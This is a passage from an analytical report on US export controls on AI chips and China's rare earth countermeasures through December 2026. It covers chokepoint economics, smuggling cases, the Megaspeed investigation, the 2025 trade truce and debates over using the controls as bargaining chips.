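However, the study also contains evidence that Washington can often compel a foreign firm if it is prepared to name the firm's customers or products and accept the diplomatic consequences. Siemens dropped its distributors once Washington put them on the Entity List, and the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to restrict their own equipment makers. In October 2023, the United States extended its rules to certain advanced lithography machines even if they contained no American parts.

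Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, explain why American power over the chip trade can exceed the country's share of it. They divide the industry into four networks (design, raw materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips) and find that the United States is central only in design. That position was enough to let it restrict trade in assembled chips, although it accounted for only 13 percent of that trade worldwide in 2019. Their result for equipment probably understates American leverage, since trade totals combine many kinds of machines and can hide a near monopoly in one of them.

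Forcing firms to comply also gives them a reason to remove whatever makes them subject to American law. Merck said it had replaced many US-origin components. Dallas cites a report that even KLA, an American equipment maker, considered removing American content from its products so it could keep selling them to China.

### How near a monopoly has to be

Fishman's *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026) sets three conditions for a true chokepoint. One country, or a group of close allies, must dominate the market. Buyers must have no substitutes in the short term. The country using the chokepoint must be able to hurt the target much more than it hurts itself. Fishman defines dominance as close to 90 percent of the market, and Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips.

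Arithmetic shows why leading the market is not enough. If suppliers with a share *s* of the market withdraw, the remaining firms must multiply their output by 1/(1 − *s*) to meet the same demand. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that those firms can double their output every year.

| Share withdrawn | Share left | Growth needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | Twentyfold | 4.3 years |
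| 90% | 10% | Tenfold | 3.3 years |
| 80% | 20% | Fivefold | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | Twofold | 1 year |

When a dominant supplier's market share falls from 95 to 90 percent, the expansion its rivals need to replace it halves, from 20 times their current output to 10, while a fall from 50 to 45 percent only reduces it from 2 times to about 1.8. Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger reach a similar result with a formal model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. A dominant country's power in the model rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply of an input, so a target can gain a good deal of security from modest diversification.

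A single allied defector can matter a lot. If the coalition controls 95 percent of a machine's supply and a member firm with 15 percent of the total decides to sell to China, the share outside the coalition's control rises from 5 to 20 percent.

The arithmetic doesn't account for how hard the product is to make. Fishman gives the example of medical masks. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and Beijing's export curbs caused severe shortages. But within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Production of advanced chips is harder to expand, because a new producer needs scarce machines and years of practice. The time in the last column may therefore be too short for chips.

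Fishman's third condition carries a cost. China provided roughly 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before the October 2022 controls, according to analysts' estimates in RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025). Losing that revenue would be a heavy blow in a normal market, but Nvidia had plenty of other buyers during the AI boom, so the controls cost the United States less than they would in a slump.

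### Controls that spread and leak

The closest historical precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld technology from the Soviet bloc. It began work in 1949 and closed in 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes from CoCom that lists of controlled goods grow, that the target gets much of the technology anyway, and that allies quarrel over enforcement.

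In the 1980s the US Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The controls on China have grown too. Dallas counts more than 800 Chinese organizations added to the main US export blacklists since 1997, over 80 percent of them since 2018. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes critics' fear that the Biden administration's "small yard" of restricted technologies would expand indefinitely as China's abilities changed.

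The Soviet Union had about a thousand KGB agents working to steal foreign technology by the early 1980s. It also bought technology from foreign companies, including Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg, whose milling machines helped it build quieter submarines. The Defense Department estimated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s.

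Relations among the allies also became harder to manage. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023) recounts that CoCom's early members depended on American aid and largely accepted American priorities. By the 1980s Europe and Japan had leading technology companies of their own and wanted a shorter list of controlled goods. China is a much bigger commercial temptation than the Soviet bloc was. It is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, while the Soviet bloc never made up more than about 10 percent of CoCom members' trade.

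The economist Philip Hanson concluded that CoCom's embargo "probably" did constrain Soviet military development. The Soviet economy was bad at using the technology it acquired, so historians can't easily separate the effects of the controls from those of central planning. Chinese firms absorb technology far better, so each leak helps China more than it would have helped the Soviet Union. But even the reduced Soviet-era lead of 4–6 years would be enough for an American official who expected AI to be decisive within that time.

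### Smuggling, rented chips and Megaspeed

Smugglers have moved significant quantities of AI chips. Journalists cited in *Hard Then, Harder Now* reported that smugglers moved $1 billion of Nvidia chips during the first months of the second Trump administration. *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips* (Tian 2026) describes a federal case in which prosecutors allege that conspirators sent at least $510 million of servers to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. The conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto dummy servers, which auditors found when they visited the supposed buyer in Southeast Asia.

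A Chinese military-linked university on the US export blacklist since 2001 recorded buying two Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026, and had earlier contracted for access to 16 more. Eighteen chips are too few to train a leading AI model but may be enough for useful weapons research. How much such a leak matters therefore depends on whether the controls aim to hold back China's AI industry or to keep chips from its military.

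Many companies didn't need to smuggle chips because they could rent access to them. As CSET's Emily Weinstein said in 2023, Chinese firms could legally use Nvidia's A100 through a cloud provider.

Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell lawful computing from smuggling. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. According to the Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), the department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list and federal agents inspected the company. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation.

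Yet in November 2025, five months later, Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips worth roughly $787 million into Malaysia, according to Malaysian trade records. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays this finding from Bloomberg, which also found that Nvidia had undercounted the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners by 50,000. Nvidia says its ban has stayed in force since June 2025. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026).

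None of this proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The imports into Malaysia are consistent with ordinary data centre use, and before November 2026 a non-Chinese company could generally rent such computing power to Chinese customers. The case is stronger evidence about the panopticon effect, because even though Nvidia dominates the market, neither it nor the US government had reliable figures on where Nvidia's products went.

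### What would count as success

Fishman illustrates the difference between denial and coercion with a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If Washington wants to deter the invasion by threatening to cut off chips, it should first let China become more dependent on them and hold the cutoff in reserve. If it wants to reduce China's ability to invade, it should cut off the chips now. A government can't fully pursue both strategies with the same chips.

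The Trump administration has been divided along these lines, and each side's policy would look like a failure by the other's standard. Secretary of State Marco Rubio favored tighter controls to slow China's AI, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting China "addicted" to American chips.

Coercion succeeds if Beijing changes a policy in response to a threat or an offer of relief. The October 2022 controls came with no offer of relief, so China's refusal to change course is weak evidence of whether they worked. Denial succeeds to the extent that China has less computing power than it would have had without the controls. China's computing power could grow every year even if the controls were succeeding, and China could remain behind for unrelated reasons.

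RealClearWorld argues that the controls must also slow China significantly and give the United States time to strengthen its own lead, and that American policy was falling short on both counts in December 2025. Whether the United States strengthens its lead is a sensible test of the whole strategy, but failing that test might reflect weak investment at home rather than a weak chokepoint.

### What the measurements can show

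China's total chip output fell by 17 percent in the first two months of 2023 compared with a year earlier. Ansgar Baums, writing for the Stimson Center, treats this as an early sign that the October 2022 export controls had an effect, which Chinese firms soon adapted to. The drop is weak evidence of even a temporary effect, because most of the chips counted were ordinary ones that the controls did not target, and demand for chips was low worldwide at the time.

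SMIC's progress is better evidence about adaptation. It has made 5-nanometre chips without the extreme ultraviolet machines that ASML is barred from selling it, though TSMC had reached 3 nanometres by then and got many more usable chips from each wafer. This disproves any claim that the controls would keep Chinese chipmakers from getting past 14 nanometres. It doesn't show how much each chip costs or how many SMIC could make, which matters more for AI because developers need tens of thousands of chips.

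One expert quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* estimated that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's H800 chips, a weaker version made for China, to match 1,000 H100s. That estimate suggests that relying on weaker chips makes AI development much more expensive for Chinese firms, but not impossible. Better software can offset part of the added expense, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 when its R1 model rivaled American ones despite using far fewer chips.

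Chinese companies also have less computing power for AI than American ones. A shortage of electricity probably doesn't explain the gap, because China has abundant energy. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient, which fits the view that chips are the bottleneck.

But a count of the chips inside China leaves out those that Chinese firms rent abroad. It also can't separate the effect of the controls from the lead that Nvidia and TSMC already had. The controls very probably account for a substantial part of the gap, because Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips in large numbers until Washington stopped them.

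Huawei's chips are nevertheless good enough to run a leading Chinese model for commercial use. In February 2025 the company's cloud business began offering DeepSeek's models on its Ascend chips. But running a finished model is easier to spread across weaker chips than training a new one, and the launch doesn't show whether Ascend chips could have trained such a model or how many Huawei can supply.

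## How China responded and what happened to the controls

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, for seven years. ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. Because it depended on American chips, it stopped most of its operations within weeks. President Trump then offered ZTE a deal, and in July the department lifted the ban after the company agreed to pay a $1 billion fine. The US offered Huawei no such deal when it imposed controls on that company the next year. Chinese leaders had subsidized chipmaking for years, but they now saw self-reliance as urgent.

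China also built a legal system for restricting its own exports. The Export Control Law of 2020 let the government require licences on national security grounds and retaliate against countries that misuse their controls. In late 2024 China added detailed regulations on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use all three.

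China already met the theory's first condition, jurisdiction, because the plants that process these materials are in China. The new laws helped it meet the second condition, which is having institutions that can use that authority.

### Why refining matters more than ore

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, most of which are not especially rare. Sanderson (2026) explains in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* that miners cannot extract them one at a time, and that separating them can take hundreds of chemical stages. Some also occur in tiny amounts. A tonne of rare earths from average bastnasite, the main ore at California's Mountain Pass mine, contains about 120 kilograms of neodymium, a basic ingredient of strong magnets. It contains only about 300 grams of dysprosium, which keeps those magnets working at high temperatures. Until 2025 there was very little commercial production of dysprosium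 outside China.

Having the ore gives a country much less leverage than refining it. Myanmar's clays are the world's biggest source of heavy rare earths, the group that includes dysprosium, but China imports and refines them. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A carmaker that loses its Chinese supply therefore can't simply turn to Myanmar. Sanderson still counts the reliance on Myanmar as a strategic weakness for China, because China could lose access to the ore.

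China has tried to keep other countries from copying its rare earth refineries. In December 2023 it banned exports of technology for separating rare earths. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for processing equipment and know-how, including design drawings and simulation data, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Washington restricts exports of chipmaking machines for a similar reason. Farrell and Newman explained lock-in mainly by the cost of leaving a network, which governments are deliberately raising with these controls.

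Licensing also shows Beijing who buys what. In Johnson and Triolo's *Navigating China's Rare Earth Export Controls*, the supply chain consultant Cameron Johnson reports that some applicants had to provide customers' identities, chemical compositions and photographs of their production lines. This panopticon effect is in one way more intrusive than the one at SWIFT, because a chemical recipe could help a Chinese competitor make the product, whereas a payment message identifies the parties to a deal. Some companies' contracts also forbid them to name their customers, so they must either break the contract or go without a licence.

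### The bargains of 2025

On April 4, 2025, shortly after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium but not neodymium. Sinolytics' *China's REE export controls* reports that shipments of the controlled materials to the United States fell from over $20 million in March to under $1 million by July. China therefore gave up very little revenue, while its customers faced the prospect of idle car factories. Few measures come closer to meeting Fishman's condition that a chokepoint must hurt the target much more than the country using it.

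China's rare earth controls were also selective. Sanderson finds that they barely reduced its magnet exports over 2025 as a whole, but exports of heavy rare earth oxides fell, especially to Japan and the United States. Beijing wants foreigners to buy finished magnets, which earn China more than the raw material and keep foreign buyers dependent on Chinese factories.

Washington responded in late May by stopping sales of chip design software to China. In April it had begun requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker AI chip designed to comply with earlier controls. In June negotiators in London agreed on a "framework deal" under which China would speed up rare earth licences. In early July the United States let the software companies resume sales, and later that month it told Nvidia that it would license the H20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip",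 although the government had justified them on national security grounds three months earlier.

The deal did not last long. On September 29, BIS issued an affiliates rule, which extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced much wider controls. It added five rare earths to its control list and, as White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* explains, claimed authority over trade between foreign countries for the first time. A Korean firm selling Chinese dysprosium to a Dutch one, for instance, would need a licence from Beijing. The rules would also cover some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, and Beijing would review uses in advanced chipmaking case by case.

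The resemblance to the foreign direct product rule was deliberate. The scholar Li Xing told Inside Retail (2026) that "China's use of rare earths as leverage is completely learned from the West". This overstates the influence, since China had already used rare earths to pressure Japan in 2010, but the legal technique was recognizably American.

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on October 30. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from November 10 and cut some tariffs. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) also announced general licences that would mean "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". This was an exaggeration because, as China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025)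 pointed out, the suspension did not apply to the licensing system that China had introduced in April.

The truce left the October 2022 chip controls in place. Beijing obtained a pause in a rule that made the blacklists harder to evade, a real concession but a much smaller one than an end to the chip controls.

### Washington approves the H200, and Beijing hesitates

In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20. BIS changed its policy in January 2026 and began reviewing applications individually. Nvidia had to bring the chips from Taiwan into the United States before sending them to China, so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba,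 Tencent and ByteDance.

It is hard to say how much the rare earth squeeze contributed to this decision. The decision came soon after the truce, but also after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

Beijing then withheld approval for large-scale imports of the H200, which left about 600,000 of the chips in storage in Hong Kong by November 2026. Several big internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. Even if all ten approved companies had received that many, the total would be a sixth of the number in storage. But 10,000 H200s provide about 13 times the computing power at which the November 2026 rule requires licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers.

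Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### Where the controls stand in December 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the second meeting, in Washington in September, the two governments proposed a $60 billion package of tariff cuts, but they had not completed it by November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). They also extended the trade truce, but only until January 10, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension of the American affiliates rule to the same date.

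The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19. It was warm in tone but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Days earlier, BIS had announced its rule on renting computing power. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*), but Beijing did not reinstate the measures it had suspended. On November 24 it extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban by two months.

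| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| China's wider rare earth controls (October 2025) | On hold until January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (December 2024) | On hold until January 27, 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
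| US affiliates rule (September 2025) | On hold until January 10, 2027 |
| US policy of reviewing H200 exports individually (January 2026) | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| US licences for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies (November 2026) | In force |

China's suspended controls remain on hold, but the licensing requirements it imposed in April 2025, which caused the damage that year, have stayed in force. Sanderson expects them to stay and thinks Beijing is unlikely to trade them away. Licensing lets officials slow deliveries to one country or company without announcing a ban. In 2025, British companies had more trouble with delays than with a complete cutoff.

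Trump and Xi expect to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Florida. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Ganglani that the two sides might negotiate right up to the January deadline.

### Farrell and Newman on the spread of economic weapons

In *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs in August 2025, Farrell and Newman regard the June deal as "the true opening of the age of weaponized interdependence", because the United States was now experiencing what it had long done to others. It had made concessions on chip design software and the H20 to get minerals that American manufacturers needed.

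Farrell and Newman extend the nuclear comparison in *Underground Empire* to the spread of economic weapons. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, American leaders had to consider how an adversary would respond to each move, and they built institutions and doctrines to do so. Farrell and Newman argue that Washington needs a similar effort for economic security but that the Trump administration is getting rid of the expertise it would require. They also repeat the book's call for restraint.

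The comparison with nuclear weapons fits the autumn of 2025 fairly well. Each government threatened something the other could not easily bear, and both stepped back. But unlike a nuclear arsenal, an economic weapon loses force once the other side has seen it, because a country that has lost its supply of rare earths starts building refineries. Economic weapons are also in constant use. The United States has sanctions on more than 12,000 people and firms, according to The Signal (2026). A doctrine that relied on nobody using such weapons would have little chance of working. Limits on particular kinds of use seem more realistic.

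The complaint about institutions is harder to assess from the outcome alone. More expert officials might have made the same deal, because expertise could not have supplied dysprosium in June 2025. But better preparation might have prevented the surprise, or led Washington to build stockpiles first.

### Which leverage lasts longer

Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, is much more optimistic about the American position. He argues that if both governments had used their chokepoints to the fullest, the American chip controls would have provided leverage for longer than China's rare earth controls.

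He argues that a rare earth cutoff does most of its damage at the start. Prices jump, governments step in, and mines and refineries that once looked too expensive become worth building. After the 2010 dispute with China, Japan found other suppliers and invested in capacity abroad. Refining technology is decades old and available outside China. A ban also hurts China's own magnet makers, because shortages drive up domestic prices. Chips are different, in his account, because the technology keeps advancing. By the time Chinese firms match one generation of processors, American companies have sold the next one around the world and invested the revenue in its successor.

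Camba's argument is reasonable for the long run, but his dates weaken it for the contest over AI. He expects the new Western projects to reduce China's advantage substantially if they reach planned capacity by the early 2030s. He also says that dysprosium and terbium, for which China still requires licences, will take longer to replace than other rare earths. If the next few years are decisive in AI, these alternatives will come too late to help much.

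The two kinds of leverage also work at different speeds. A shortage of rare earth magnets can stop a car factory within weeks, while a shortage of AI chips slows a country's progress over years. Rare earths are therefore more useful in a negotiation with a deadline, and chips are better suited to denying a rival technology over the long term. Camba acknowledges that Beijing's threats secured the pause in the affiliates rule.

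### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Some defenders of American technological power want to sell China more chips. In an April 2026 interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Huang argued that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country". The reasoning resembles Farrell and Newman's account of lock-in. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write programs for Nvidia's software, and the more they write, the harder it is to switch. Each sale also takes revenue and experience away from Huawei.

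Camba partly agrees. He thinks selling chips that are a generation or two old, while withholding the best ones, keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology and discourages Beijing from abandoning it.

Every chip sold to China adds to its computing power immediately, while the resulting dependence helps the United States only if Washington later uses it to threaten a cutoff. A strategy of dependence also needs a willing buyer. In the H200 episode, Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government let in only enough to relieve some of the shortage, and kept out the larger quantity that might have undercut domestic suppliers. Supporters of sales can answer that Beijing learned this caution from years of export controls and that the strategy would have worked better in 2021. They may be right, but that does little to make the strategy work now.

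### The case against bargaining with the controls

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes both American administrations for treating chips as a prize, "to be either restricted or used as a bargaining chip". It also faults Washington for scrapping the AI Diffusion Rule and relaxing the limits on the H200 while Congress was trying to tighten controls. Allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan their industries around American policy, which they can't do if it keeps changing.

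This objection is strong. Denial depends on many governments and companies refusing sales for years. A Dutch or Japanese minister will find it harder to ask firms to give up those sales if Washington may lift the same restrictions in exchange for soybean purchases and magnet supplies. That possibility also gives Beijing a reason to create new pressure, since pressure has brought concessions before.

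Chatham House mainly argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread, better algorithms reduce the computing power developers need, and countries also compete on how quickly they put AI to use. American companies can adopt efficient algorithms too, which weakens the second point. Chatham House recommends layered controls, including limits on large training runs and checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud. The November 2026 rule is a step towards those cloud checks.

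Paul Triolo, in his part of the commentary with Johnson, recommends almost the opposite. He would relax controls he considers counterproductive, such as those on memory and related tools, if Beijing promised faster and clearer rare earth licences. The disagreement is about whether a given control is working. Giving up one that has failed would do little harm, but if memory limits how many AI chips China can finish, as many supporters of the controls believe, the memory controls would be among the worst things to give up.

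### Did the controls cause the drive for self-reliance?

China was already pursuing domestic chip production years before the ZTE ban, so American controls cannot have created the policy. The government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, called for much greater domestic production of key technologies.

The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers. Before 2019, Huawei had every reason to buy the best foreign chips and have TSMC manufacture its own designs, whatever officials in Beijing preferred. Once it lost that option, it had to give Chinese suppliers its orders and engineering help, even when their products were worse. The government had struggled to create that demand with subsidies alone.

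The timing suggests that the controls sped up a Chinese drive for chip self-sufficiency that was already under way. Beijing's reluctance to import H200s is weaker evidence that the drive would continue without controls, because Beijing has seen Washington cut off ZTE and Huawei and has good reason to distrust an offer of chips. Nobody has a good estimate of how many years sooner China will reach self-sufficiency because of the controls, and that estimate matters most for judging them.

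Sanderson reaches a similar conclusion about rare earths. Beijing began managing their production in 2006 and later consolidated the industry into two state-owned groups. It already had the framework for export controls, and the trade war gave it an opportunity to speed them up.
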